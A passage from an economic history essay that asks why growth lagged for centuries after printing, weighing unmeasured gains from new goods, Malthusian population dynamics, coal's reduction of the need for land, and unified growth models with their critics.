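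After adjusting for inflation, Kelly and Ó Gráda find that the average price of a silver watch fell from around £6 in 1710 to around £2 in 1809, or 1.3 percent a year. Gold watches fell in price at the same rate. To allow for better quality, they assume that a middling watch of the 1770s was as good as one from the top quarter of the price range in the 1710s. With that adjustment, prices fell 2 percent a year, or 87 percent in a century, which is close to Smith's guess. The true fall may have been larger, because owners of cheap watches had less reason to pay for a prosecution as prices dropped.

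Ordinary workers benefited as watches became more affordable. The typical stolen silver watch was worth about 27 days' pay for a London building labourer in the 1720s and 11 days' pay in the 1790s. But watchmaking was a small industry. English workshops made about 200,000 watches a year in the late eighteenth century. At £2 each, these would have cost less than the yearly wages of 8,000 London labourers, in a country with more than 2.6 million working men. That is at most about 0.3 percent of national earnings, so even a 2 percent annual fall in watch prices would have added only 0.006 percentage points to annual real income growth.

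### Sugar, tea and coffee

Sugar, tea and coffee grew to take up much more of the family budget, reaching 8.7 percent by 1801, according to Hersh and Voth. The price of sugar fell from 32 pence a pound in 1600 to 8.3 pence in 1800, relative to prices in general. Tea fell from more than 830 pence a pound in 1690 to 72 pence in 1800.

To value these goods, Hersh and Voth ask how much extra income people would have needed to be equally well off without them. One of their methods, which they take from the economist Jerry Hausman, uses a short formula:

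gain ≈ S ÷ (2 × η)

Here S is the share of spending that goes on the good, and η is the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. A low elasticity means people keep buying when the price rises, which suggests they would miss the good badly. With a share of 8.7 percent and an elasticity of 0.4, the gain is about 11 percent of spending.

Hersh and Voth estimate elasticities from short-term changes in prices and imports, which gives a gain of 10 to 14 percent by 1801. When they instead fit a model of consumer demand to the whole path of prices and consumption since 1600, they get 7 to 9 percent. The elasticity would have to be at least 1.43 for the gain to be 3 percent or less, but their estimates range from about 0.07 to 0.64.

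Some gain is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. When Hersh and Voth use wars at sea to isolate changes in supply, they get the implausible result that people bought more sugar when it became more expensive, so they use the elasticities for tea and coffee instead. Their estimate may also be too high because English drinkers in 1801 had grown used to sweet tea and would have missed it more than their ancestors would have valued it. However, it leaves out any gains from tobacco, potatoes, tomatoes and chocolate.

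Most of the gain from these goods came in the eighteenth century, which limits what they can explain. English people consumed about 2 pounds of sugar a head each year in the 1660s, 4 pounds in the 1690s and 23 pounds in the 1790s. They drank very little tea before 1700. The gain also came partly from new methods of cultivation and the growing exploitation of enslaved people on Caribbean plantations, so it is poor evidence that English workers were becoming more productive.

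### Printed books

Printed books are the only one of these new goods that arrived at the start of the lag. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato, according to Our World in Data. A scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, so the cost per copy fell 341-fold. Book prices had fallen by only about two-thirds by 1500, presumably because buyers also paid for paper, binding and transport.

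Readers gained from a wider variety of books as well as from lower prices. Dittmar used machine learning to sort English books by topic, then measured how concentrated they were in a few topics with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each topic's share. The index is 1 if every book is about religion and 0.1 if ten topics have equal shares. Almost all English books of the late fifteenth century were religious, but the range of topics grew quickly after 1500. A price index that tracks a standard book leaves out this gain.

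Even so, the benefit to readers was probably small compared with their total income. With the elasticity of 1.4 that Buringh and van Zanden assume for books, Hausman's formula gives a rough gain of 36 percent of what families spent on them. Families that spent 1 percent of their income on books would have gained about 0.4 percent of their income, or 1.25 percent if the elasticity was 0.4. Spending of 1 percent is probably a generous estimate for most families, since Württemberg couples in the eighteenth century owned only about two books on average. At an elasticity of 1.4, families would have had to spend 28 percent of their income on books to match the 10 percent gain from sugar, tea and coffee.

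This calculation leaves out any gains from applying what people read, which should already appear in the output figures.

### Longer working years

People can also raise their yearly income by working more days. De Vries argues in *The Industrious Revolution* that households in north-western Europe worked more in the long eighteenth century because they wanted to consume more, including the new goods. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) find that the number of days worked in England rose after 1600.

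Longer working years could account for much of early growth. If a labourer worked 200 days in 1600 and 300 in 1800 at the same daily wage, yearly income would rise by half, or 0.2 percent a year. British output per person grew at about that rate between 1280 and 1800. But the labourer would be no more productive and would have given up 100 days of rest. Yearly income therefore overstates gains in living standards when people work more, though it understates them when new goods appear.

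Accounting for the extra days of work lowers estimates of productivity growth that start from output per person, because researchers have to subtract what those days contributed. It raises the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, to 3 percent per decade from 1600 and 6 percent from 1810, because they start from daily wages, which the extra days should have pushed down.

Historians disagree about whether working years lengthened at all. Clark and van der Werf (1998) find little sign that they did between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century. *The Consumer Revolution* defends Clark's view that the English were no wealthier in 1800 than in 1400. It argues that historians misinterpreted probate inventories when they inferred a boom in consumption and work between 1600 and 1750.

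This objection does little to weaken Hersh and Voth's results, because they measure consumption from imports. But import records cannot show whether families worked longer to pay for their tea. With tea 91 percent cheaper, many could have afforded it without working longer hours.

### How much growth the figures miss

A simple calculation shows how much any one good could matter:

missed growth = share of spending × unmeasured yearly fall in price

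If people spend 5 percent of their income on a good whose price falls 2 percent a year, an index that misses the fall understates real income growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. The table applies this calculation to the goods above, assuming the index misses the whole fall in price. The 1 percent share for books is a generous guess.

| Good and period | Share of spending (%) | Yearly fall in price (%) | Growth missed (percentage points a year) |
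|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 1600–1800 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Tea, 1690–1800 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| Watches, 1710–1809 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.006 |
| Books, 1460–1800 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.007 |

Together these come to about 0.12 percentage points a year in the eighteenth century. This is too high, because the shares for sugar and tea date from around 1800, and people spent almost nothing on either good when prices began to fall. Halving those two shares brings the total to about 0.07. Hersh and Voth's results imply a similar figure, since a gain of 10 percent is 0.05 percent a year if it built up from 1600 and 0.09 percent if it built up from 1690.

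The lag remains even under a much more extreme assumption. Suppose that everything except food, which made up 30 percent of the Phelps Brown and Hopkins basket in total, improved as quickly as watches, and that the index missed all of this improvement. Measured growth of 0.2 percent a year would then be 0.6 percentage points too low, and true growth would be 0.8 percent, about half the rate since the takeoff. Other goods are unlikely to have improved that fast, since lighting improved by only 0.04 percent a year. For true growth to have been 1.5 percent, goods that made up 65 percent of spending would have had to improve as fast as watches, and many of them would have been foods such as bread.

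### Growth after 1800

Official figures also understate growth after 1800, so correcting only the earlier period would make the two periods look more alike than they were. If families spent 1 percent of their income on light, the index understated growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year after 1800 but by less than 0.001 before. Consumers also gained from cheaper versions of familiar goods. *Spinning Welfare* (Leunig and Voth, 2011) uses the same techniques to value the fall in the price of cotton after inventors mechanised spinning.

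Hersh and Voth emphasise that sugar, tea and coffee did more for consumers than most recent new goods. They compare the English gain of about 10 percent with an estimate that a wider range of imports raised real income in the United States by 2.2 to 2.6 percent between 1970 and 2000. But the American gain took only 30 years. At 0.07 to 0.09 percent a year, it was about as fast as the English gain, even if the whole English gain came after 1690.

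Better measurement would therefore not remove the lag. Adding 10 percent to British output per person in 1800 raises average growth between 1600 and 1800 from 0.33 to 0.38 percent a year, which is still only about a quarter of the rate since the takeoff. The new goods also would not make up for the fall in real wages, which were 25 to 50 percent lower in 1800 than in 1450 in the Phelps Brown and Hopkins series. Even if wages fell by only 25 percent, adding 14 percent for the new goods would leave them about 15 percent below their 1450 level.

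Watchmakers were steadily cutting their costs decades before the first cotton mills, which makes it more plausible that technical progress in England started early and gradually.

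## How population growth and scarce land absorbed early gains

Population growth is one possible explanation for the lag. It absorbed part of England's productivity growth after 1600, but it was too slow to have offset rapid gains.

### How a better technique turns into more people

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) sets out the mechanism in a simple model. The model assumes that the amount of land never changes and that families spend a fixed share of their income on raising children, so 10 percent more income means 10 percent more surviving children.

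In a hypothetical village, 100 workers harvest 2 tonnes of grain each and have just enough children to replace themselves. A new crop rotation then raises the harvest by 20 percent. If α, the weight of land in production, is one half, the village develops as follows.

| Generation | Workers | Tonnes per worker |
|---|---|---|
| First, when the rotation arrives | 100 | 2.40 |
| Second | 120 | 2.19 |
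| Third | 131 | 2.09 |
| Fourth | 138 | 2.05 |
| Long run | 144 | 2.00 |

The first generation enjoys the whole gain and raises 120 children. The children have less land each, so they harvest less per worker than their parents did, but still more than 2 tonnes. The population therefore keeps growing until income falls back to 2 tonnes per worker. The village ends up with 44 percent more people and a harvest of 288 tonnes instead of 200.

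In this model, long-run income per person depends on what children cost and the share of income parents spend on them, and not on technology. Technologically advanced societies should therefore have been more crowded than others but no richer.

### Technology and crowding in 1500

To test this prediction, Ashraf and Galor compare countries in 1500. They measure technology by how long ago people in each country took up farming, since societies that farmed earlier had more time to develop writing, metalworking and cities. They also control for latitude, access to coasts and rivers, and continent. The table shows their results for the 31 countries with income estimates.

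| A 1 percent increase in | Change in population density (%) | Change in income per person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Land productivity | 0.58 | 0.04 |

A country that had farmed for 10 percent longer, typically about 500 more years, had around 14 percent more people per square kilometre but only 1.5 percent more income. The effect on income is not statistically significant.

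Countries that farmed early might have been crowded because of some other advantage. Ashraf and Galor therefore use the number of wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate in each region to predict when farming began. In the 96 countries with these data, the effect of earlier farming on population density rises from 1.39 to 2.08. Too few countries have income estimates to run the same test for income.

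The historical figures are a bigger problem. The population estimates come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries "little more than guesses". Angus Maddison's income estimates are also uncertain. If the compilers assumed that advanced societies were crowded and that nearly everyone was poor, they would have built the Malthusian result into the data. Ashraf and Galor consider this possibility for the income figures and report that Maddison denied it.

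Even if the figures are right, they describe a very slow process. By 1500 people in most of these countries had been farming for thousands of years, so their populations had had plenty of time to grow to the size their technology could support. The comparison cannot show whether population growth could have absorbed the gains from printing within 150 years.

### More people, more inventors

Population may also have affected technology. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. Better technology then supports more people, who improve technology faster, so a larger population should grow faster.

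World population growth did speed up in this way. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and about 0.45 percent in the late eighteenth century. Kremer estimates that annual growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. Most of these figures come from the atlas that Guinnane criticises, but the acceleration is so large that moderate errors would not remove it.

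Kremer's other evidence is a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another. When Europeans renewed contact after 1492, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. But the Old World also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which could explain much of its lead.

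If Kremer is right, the people who absorbed the gains from early techniques also helped to produce later techniques. Population growth could not absorb every gain indefinitely, because a population can grow only so fast. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person has to rise. This does not explain why income rose first in Britain, however, since countries can use ideas from elsewhere and do not depend on the number of inventors at home.

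### How steady progress keeps wages up

Income in the village fell back to 2 tonnes because its farmers made only one improvement. If they had kept improving their methods, the population would always have been catching up and income would have stayed higher. Bouscasse and colleagues derive a formula for the wage at which such an economy settles:

log wage = μ ÷ (α × γ) + constant

Here μ is productivity growth per decade and α is the weight of land. When income rises by 1 percent, population growth rises by γ percentage points per decade. The constant reflects other influences on births and deaths, such as hygiene and marriage customs.

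When they allow the number of days people worked to vary, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α was 0.49 and γ was 0.09 before industrialisation. If productivity grows by 3 percent per decade (μ = 0.03), the population must grow by 0.03 ÷ 0.49, or about 6 percent, per decade to keep wages level. People will have that many surviving children only if the logarithm of the wage is 0.06 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.68, higher than it would be without progress, which makes the wage about twice as high. If productivity grows by 6 percent per decade, the wage roughly quadruples.

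A Malthusian economy can therefore be fairly prosperous as long as its techniques keep improving. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that modest progress over a few centuries could have produced golden ages such as those of Song China and Holland, which historians have often cited as evidence against Malthus. When progress stopped, wages would have taken centuries to fall back.

### How quickly population responded

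The faster population grew in response to higher wages, the more progress it could absorb. Economists measure the speed of this response by its half-life, the time a population needs to make up half of its losses after a plague. Wages take equally long to lose half of their gain from a single improvement. In the village, the half-life is one generation.

In England it took much longer. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a half-life of 116 years before industrialisation if working days varied, and 354 years if they did not. Lee and Anderson had earlier estimated 107 years, and Crafts and Mills 431 years. These estimates are very uncertain. If working days varied, the credible interval for γ alone implies a half-life of anywhere from about 75 to 210 years. If they were constant, the evidence is also consistent with population not responding to income at all. Still, all four estimates are much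 longer than a single generation.

Population responded slowly to higher incomes. Even a doubling of income raised population growth by only about 6 percentage points per decade. Births and deaths may not have depended much on modest changes in income. Parents who earned more may also have spent the money on the children they already had.

Population responded too slowly to hide a large early gain from printing. Suppose new techniques had raised English wages by half in 1450 and then stopped improving. Wages in 1600 would still have been about 18 percent higher than without those techniques if the gain had a half-life of 116 years, and about 35 percent higher if it had a half-life of 354 years. The productivity estimates, which already allow for changes in population, show no such gain before 1600.

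Population growth offsets productivity gains more easily when those gains are slow. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, a rate of 10.4 percent per decade. With α at 0.49, that rate cancels out productivity growth of about 5 percent per decade. Productivity grew by only 2 or 3 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, so population growth could hold wages back for long periods.

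Population growth did not hold wages back completely. Robinson (2023) observes in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”* that real wages and population both grew after about 1600, and that the simple Malthusian model then "falls apart". The version with steady progress and a slow population response fits the evidence better, because it allows wages and population to rise together for centuries.

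### How coal reduced the need for land

Population growth lowers wages less when production depends less on land. In their main version, which assumes a constant number of working days, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this dependence, α, fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. By these estimates, 10 percent more land would have raised output by about 5 percent in 1760 but by less than 3 percent in 1860.

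They infer this fall mainly from rents. In their model, α is also the share of output that goes to landowners, so rents should have kept pace with output if land had remained as important. But rents rose only modestly after 1760, while the population and capital stock grew very fast.

The main reason was coal. Horses need pasture, workers need food and firewood comes from forests, so an economy that relies on them for energy needs more land as it grows. Steinsson, one of the researchers, explains in an essay on the findings that coal-fired steam engines removed much of this need for land. The following figures for England and Wales, in petajoules a year, come from the historian E. A. Wrigley.

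| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, people and firewood | 58 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 120 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |

The weight given to land, α, has a large effect on estimates of productivity. If α had stayed at 0.54, productivity would have had to rise by about 90 percent between 1740 and 1860 just to stop population growth from lowering wages. At 0.29, a rise of about 40 percent would have been enough. Wages in fact rose, so a model that holds α constant produces a very high estimate of productivity growth after 1800, 16 percent per decade, compared with 5 percent when α is allowed to fall.

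The lower figure, 5 percent, understates how much new techniques mattered after 1800 because it leaves out one of their most important achievements, the steam engine's effect on the need for land. The steam engine was itself a new technique, so this effect is part of what knowledge did for the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether to count it as productivity depends on how detailed the model is.

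Coal may also have begun to replace land before 1760. It already supplied half of all energy in 1700, when steam engines were still unimportant and people burned it mostly for heat. Bouscasse and colleagues hold α constant until 1760 because their data on rents and capital start then. If land was already becoming less important, some of the productivity growth they find after 1600 came from burning coal instead of wood.

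### Why wages stagnated before 1800

English real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity grew. In other wage series, the stagnation lasts a few decades into the nineteenth century. Economists call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that the gains from industry went overwhelmingly to capitalists.

Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the pause to population growth, which cancelled the effect of better techniques on wages. Robert Allen also concludes that wages would not have stagnated without population growth, but he gives a larger role to the slow accumulation of capital. In his model, workers had too few tools and machines until investment caught up.

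Engels could still be partly right. The model of Bouscasse and colleagues holds workers' and capitalists' shares of output fixed before 1760, so it could not detect a shift from one to the other in that period. In its estimates for the period after 1760, capital's share rose from 23 to 35 percent and labour's from 23 to 36 percent, while landowners' share fell. This is evidence against the idea that capitalists gained at workers' expense, but it depends on the assumption that employers competed for workers and paid them what they added to output. Robinson asks whether that assumption is anachronistic. If employers' power over workers grew in the eighteenth century, wages could have stagnated even without a growing population.

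It is also unclear why the population grew so fast while daily wages were stagnant. Bouscasse and colleagues can explain most of the growth after 1740 if people were working more days a year, because yearly incomes would then have risen substantially. But if people were not working more days, as some historians believe, the population probably grew mainly for other reasons, such as fewer deaths from disease. That growth would still have held wages down, but it would not have been a response to better techniques.

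## Models in which knowledge builds up before growth begins

Population growth could not have hidden a large early gain from printing. There may have been no early gain, because knowledge may have to build up for centuries before anyone can make money from it. Economists have explored this possibility in unified growth theory. In *From Stagnation to Growth*, Galor (2004) describes such theories as accounts of how income, technology and population developed together over human history, from Malthusian stagnation to sustained growth.

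### A new technology that costs too much to use

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, imagine an economy that can make the same good in two ways. Family farms need land, while factories need only workers and capital:

Farms: Y = M × K^0.1 × N^0.6 × L^0.3

Factories: Y = S × K^0.4 × N^0.6

Y is output, K is capital, N is labour and L is land. M is the productivity of farms and S is the productivity of factories. Each improves at a steady rate that nobody in the model influences. Every 35 years, M rises by 3.2 percent (about 0.09 percent a year) and S by 51.8 percent (about 1.2 percent a year). Hansen and Prescott chose these rates to match English population growth before 1800 and income growth in industrial countries after the Second World War.

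At first S is so low that a factory would lose money. Businesses open factories only when a unit of output costs less to make than it sells for:

(1 ÷ S) × (r ÷ 0.4)^0.4 × (w ÷ 0.6)^0.6 < 1

Here w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital, and the price of output is 1. As long as farms produce everything, population growth cancels out the improvements in farming, so w and r stay the same. But S keeps rising, so the cost of factory production must eventually fall below 1, which makes a takeoff inevitable in this model. Once it begins, workers and capital move into factories, and within three generations farms use less than 1 percent of either.

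Suppose a technology starts at one-tenth of the productivity it needs to come into use and improves by 1 percent a year. It will go unused for ln(10) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 231 years.

| Year | Productivity of the new technology, as a percentage of what it needs | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none |
| 100 | 27 | none |
| 200 | 73 | none |
| 231 | 100 | begins |

In year 200 the technology is more than seven times as productive as at the start, but it is not yet in use, so it has not affected measured output. If it improved by 2 percent a year, it would come into use after about 116 years. If it started at one-twentieth of the required productivity and improved by 1 percent a year, it would take about 301 years.

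At Hansen and Prescott's rate of 1.2 percent a year, a technology that went unused from 1450 to 1800 must have started at about 1/65 of the productivity it needed to be worth using. The rate is not absurd for those centuries, since books per head grew by roughly 1 percent a year. But twice as many books need not make a technology twice as productive, and nobody can measure the productivity of factories that had not yet been built. The model shows that a long lag is possible, but not that this mechanism caused the lag in Europe.

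### More people, faster progress and schooling

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, explain why technical progress speeds up instead of taking its rate as given. In their model, the rate of progress, g, depends on the schooling of the current generation, e, and the size of the population, P:

g = g(e, P)

More schooling and more people both raise the rate of progress, g, and some progress occurs even without schooling. Parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate them, and they choose no schooling unless g exceeds a threshold.

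Galor and Weil take the reason for this threshold from Theodore Schultz, an economist who studied farming. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents if methods stay the same for generations. Rapid change makes the parents' experience less valuable, so children gain more from an education that helps them judge new methods.

Suppose technology improves by half a percent per generation for every million people, and schooling is worth its cost only if technology improves by more than 5 percent per generation. In a country of 6 million people, technology improves by 3 percent per generation, so parents don't pay for schooling. But better technology still feeds more people, so the population grows. Once it passes 10 million, parents begin to educate their children, who improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable still.

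The economy goes through three stages. In the Malthusian stage, progress is slow and population growth absorbs the gains. In the next stage, which Galor and Weil call post-Malthusian, progress is faster and income rises, but parents use part of the extra income to have more children. In the modern stage, parents have fewer children and spend more on each, so population growth slows and income rises quickly.

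For a range of medium-sized populations, the model has two stable outcomes. A society without schooling stays without it, while one that already has enough schooling keeps it and grows faster. Above a certain population, the outcome without schooling disappears. A society could therefore stagnate for a long time although a better outcome was already possible, and then change quickly without any new event to trigger it.

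### More inventors and better rewards

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also assumes that more people have more ideas, but adds that societies differ in how well they reward inventors. Leaving out temporary shocks such as war and famine, the model has two main equations:

Y = A × N^(2/3) × T^(1/3)

new ideas = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, N is the number of people producing goods, T is land, R is the number of people looking for ideas, and δ is a constant. Jones sets λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of inventors produces only about 68 percent more ideas, because some of them discover the same thing. He sets φ at 0.5, so earlier discoveries make new ones easier. The share of workers who look for ideas equals the share of output that society pays to inventors through patents, prizes or patrons.

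With these equations, income can grow for good only if ideas accumulate fast enough to outrun the shortage of land:

λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1/3

Jones's values easily meet this condition, with a left-hand side of 1.5. If each discovery made the next one much harder, with φ below −1.25, the condition would fail. Technology would then improve forever without producing a takeoff, because population growth would absorb every gain.

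Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001) simulates the world economy from 25,000 BC onwards. In the simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold by the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, easier discovery for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for a factor of 245. If inventors' share of output had stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4 percent instead of rising to 5 percent, the takeoff would have come more than 300 years later. Jones at first called the rise in this share the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth, but added "arguably" in the published version.

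This result does little to explain the lag, because most of the increase in inventors' share comes after 1900. According to Jones, population and rewards were about equally important before then. The simulated takeoff is also late. Consumption per person, in 1990 dollars, rises from $559 in 1800 to only $603 in 1900, and then to $3,116 in 2000. A world average should rise later than British income, but it should still have grown more than this during the nineteenth century.

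### Basic knowledge and invention for profit

*Luddites, the Industrial Revolution, and the Demographic Transition* (O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor, 2012) separates two kinds of knowledge that resemble Mokyr's propositional and prescriptive knowledge. Basic knowledge is free for anyone to use and grows with the education of the population. Applied knowledge consists of firms' techniques, which inventors can keep to themselves for a time and profit from.

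In the model by O'Rourke and colleagues, firms do research only if they expect the profit to exceed the cost, and the cost falls as basic knowledge grows. At first research costs too much, so basic knowledge accumulates while techniques stay the same. Once basic knowledge passes a threshold, research becomes profitable and productivity starts to rise. O'Rourke and colleagues see this as support for Mokyr's view that the timing of the Industrial Revolution depended on the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment. The model shows that this view is internally consistent, but it assumes that basic knowledge lowers research costs, so it cannot be evidence that science actually lowered them.

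Inventors in the model also choose which workers to make more productive. The ratio of skilled to unskilled wages is:

skilled wage ÷ unskilled wage = (U ÷ H)^(1/σ) × (B ÷ C)^((σ−1)/σ)

U and H are the numbers of unskilled and skilled workers. B is the productivity of techniques for skilled workers, and C is the productivity of techniques for unskilled workers. σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other, and O'Rourke and colleagues assume it is above 1. If B equals C, σ is 2, and there are four unskilled workers for each skilled one, then skilled workers earn twice as much as unskilled ones. If inventors then double C, skilled workers earn 41 percent more than unskilled ones.

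Most workers in the eighteenth century had little education, so inventors could expect to earn more from machines that such workers could use. The first inventions therefore reduce the value of skill. This helps explain the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811. Later, higher wages allow more parents to pay for schooling, and as the number of educated workers grows, inventors start to design techniques for them.

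### Predictions and the historical record

The four models predict different sequences of events.

| Model | Knowledge | Population | Schooling | Fertility | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Prescott | improves steadily, long before factories open | grows slowly, then fast, then levels off | not in the model | rises, then falls, by assumption | flat until factories open, then rise |
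| Galor and Weil | speeds up as population grows | grows before the takeoff and faster during it | begins once progress is fast enough | rises, then falls as schooling spreads | rise slowly, then quickly |
| Jones | speeds up with population and rewards | growth speeds up, then slows | not in the model | rises, then falls as wages grow | nearly flat, then rise |
| O'Rourke and colleagues | basic knowledge first, techniques later | grows faster, then more slowly | little or none at first, then rises | rises, then falls as schooling spreads | skilled workers lose ground first and gain later |

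The models of Hansen and Prescott and of O'Rourke and colleagues allow knowledge to grow for centuries without affecting output, as European knowledge seems to have done after 1450. In the models of Galor and Weil and of Jones, any advance in technology raises productivity immediately, so slow growth before 1800 means that useful technology was advancing slowly. An economist who accepts either of these last two models would have to say that most of what Europeans learned in the first 150 years of printing was of no use in production.

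Mokyr and Voth compare unified growth models with what economic historians know about Europe. Population size is a weak predictor of growth. China's population grew from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without a takeoff. Britain's population hardly grew in the half century before 1750, shortly before its Industrial Revolution began, and larger European countries did not grow faster than smaller ones. Galor and Weil could reply that their model describes the world as a whole, in which ideas cross borders. That would answer the evidence from individual countries, but it makes the model much harder to test, because there is only one world to observe.

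Mokyr and Voth also object that British population growth accelerated in the mid-eighteenth century, before new techniques had much effect on output per person, whereas in Galor and Weil's model faster technical progress comes first. Later estimates weaken this objection. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity began to rise around 1600, which would put technical progress well over a century before the faster population growth.

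Schooling fits Galor and Weil's model poorly at the time of the British takeoff and better afterwards. By their figures, average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born between 1801 and 1805 to 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. But literacy stagnated while the first factories were opening, and school enrolment did not rise much until the 1870s. There is also no clear evidence that education became more valuable. According to figures that Mokyr and Voth take from Gregory Clark, English building craftsmen earned 65 percent more than labourers in 1700 but only 50 percent more in 1850.

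O'Rourke and colleagues' model fits these facts better because its early machines reduce the demand for skill. They also cite research on English parish records that found the unskilled share of workers rose from one in five before 1700 to almost half by 1850. But de Pleijt and colleagues found that English counties with more steam engines had fewer unskilled workers. Cotton mills also competed for clockmakers. Mokyr and Voth suggest that machines may have raised the demand for the best mechanics while lowering it for weavers and other ordinary craftsmen, which a model with only two kinds of worker cannot show.

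Hansen and Prescott's model leaves out schooling, but it predicts that farm productivity would grow by only 3.2 percent every 35 years, or about 37 percent from 1500 to 1850. Robert Allen estimates that it grew by 162 percent in England over that period. Mokyr and Voth also point out that farming and industry both became more productive when growth accelerated, by some measures at similar rates.

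The model fits the evidence on land better. In the model, the takeoff comes from a shift to production that needs little land, and Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth after 1800 to this change. The fall in the value of US farmland, from 88 percent of a year's output in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990, also fits. But the land-saving technology cannot explain why English productivity was already growing two centuries before the takeoff, because nobody in the model uses it that early.

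### The late fall in fertility

In most unified growth models, fertility must eventually fall, because otherwise people could spend the gains from progress on larger families. English fertility peaked in 1871, about 70 years after the takeoff and a century after the first cotton mills. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell 29 percent, from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

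Galor and Weil have a good answer to the complaint that growth took off too late. Their model includes a post-Malthusian stage, in which income and population growth rise together, and Britain went through one. But they do not say how long this stage should last, so the model would fit a delay of thirty years as well as one of a hundred and fifty.

The cause of the fall in fertility is more of a problem for these models. Fertility fell across much of Europe within a few decades, although countries had industrialised at different times. If parents were responding to new technology, British families should have become smaller long before families elsewhere. The largest comparative study, the Princeton European Fertility Project, found no clear link between the fall and economic conditions, and the change seemed to spread among people who shared a language. Research on smaller regions has found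 more support for economic explanations. In Bavaria, for instance, the value of women's working time seems to have mattered, along with religion and politics.

Rising returns to education may not be needed to explain smaller families. In *Luddites and the Demographic Transition*, an earlier version of their paper, O'Rourke, Rahman and Taylor (2008) report that fertility falls in their simulation without any increase in the wage advantage of skilled workers. In the simulation, parents educate their children because higher incomes allow them to.

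Hansen and Prescott assume the fall rather than explain it. In their model, population growth rises until consumption has doubled, then declines until consumption reaches 18 times its original level. At its peak growth rate, their simulated population doubles in 35 years. At its average growth rate between 1740 and 1860, England's population would have taken about 70 years to double.

Fertility matters less for explaining the lag than it does for these models as a whole. The change in fertility began in the 1870s, so it cannot have caused a takeoff around 1800, although it may explain why income per person grew faster afterwards.

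### Fitting a date that is already known

Economists built all four models knowing when the takeoff had occurred, and a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any date. Hansen and Prescott start their simulation before factories are profitable and number the periods so that factories open in period 1. A different starting value for S would have moved the takeoff by centuries, and no historical evidence rules out such a value.

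Jones needs values for 19 parameters, then adjusts inventors' share of output and the size of temporary shocks until the simulated population exactly matches the historical figures. Jones says there are about as many parameters to estimate as data points, so the exact match is not evidence for the model.

The adjustments are a better test, because historians can check whether they are plausible. In the simulation, inventors' share of output is 0.44 percent in the sixteenth century, zero in the seventeenth, 0.88 percent in the eighteenth and 0.40 percent in the nineteenth. Mokyr and Voth call this history "bizarre". The simulated world has no new ideas between 1600 and 1700, the century of Galileo and Newton, because world population grew slowly in those years and, in the model, population growth is a sign of better technology.

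Jones can reply that the model's main result does not depend on these adjustments. With inventors' share fixed at 0.5 percent and no shocks, the model still produces thousands of years of very slow growth followed by a sharp acceleration, though it overestimates the population. This is a fair defence of the general mechanism, which makes growth speed up for a wide range of parameter values. The date of the takeoff is much more sensitive to those values, so the models are more useful for explaining why growth could accelerate after a long delay than why the delay lasted 350 years.

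### Why Britain was first

The models explain little about why the takeoff began in Britain. Mokyr and Voth think historians have sometimes been unfair in criticizing them for this, since models of the whole world were never meant to rank countries. But the question matters for explaining the lag, because books, scholars and ideas crossed borders. If Europe had simply needed to accumulate enough knowledge, Italy and France should have passed the threshold at about the same time as Britain.

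Wage differences cannot explain the lag in Hansen and Prescott's model. If wages are twice as high in one country as in another and capital costs the same, factory production costs about 52 percent more in the high-wage country. Productivity in the new technology grows 1.2 percent a year, which offsets that disadvantage in about 35 years. Higher wages also delay industrialisation in the model, but Britain industrialised first even though its wages were higher than those in much of Europe.

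Hansen and Prescott suggest instead that a country's policies and institutions could hold down the productivity of factories and so delay their adoption. They mention this as a possible reason England industrialised before China, where the stock of usable knowledge may have been larger. The suggestion is reasonable, but it implies that something besides knowledge determined when the threshold was reached.

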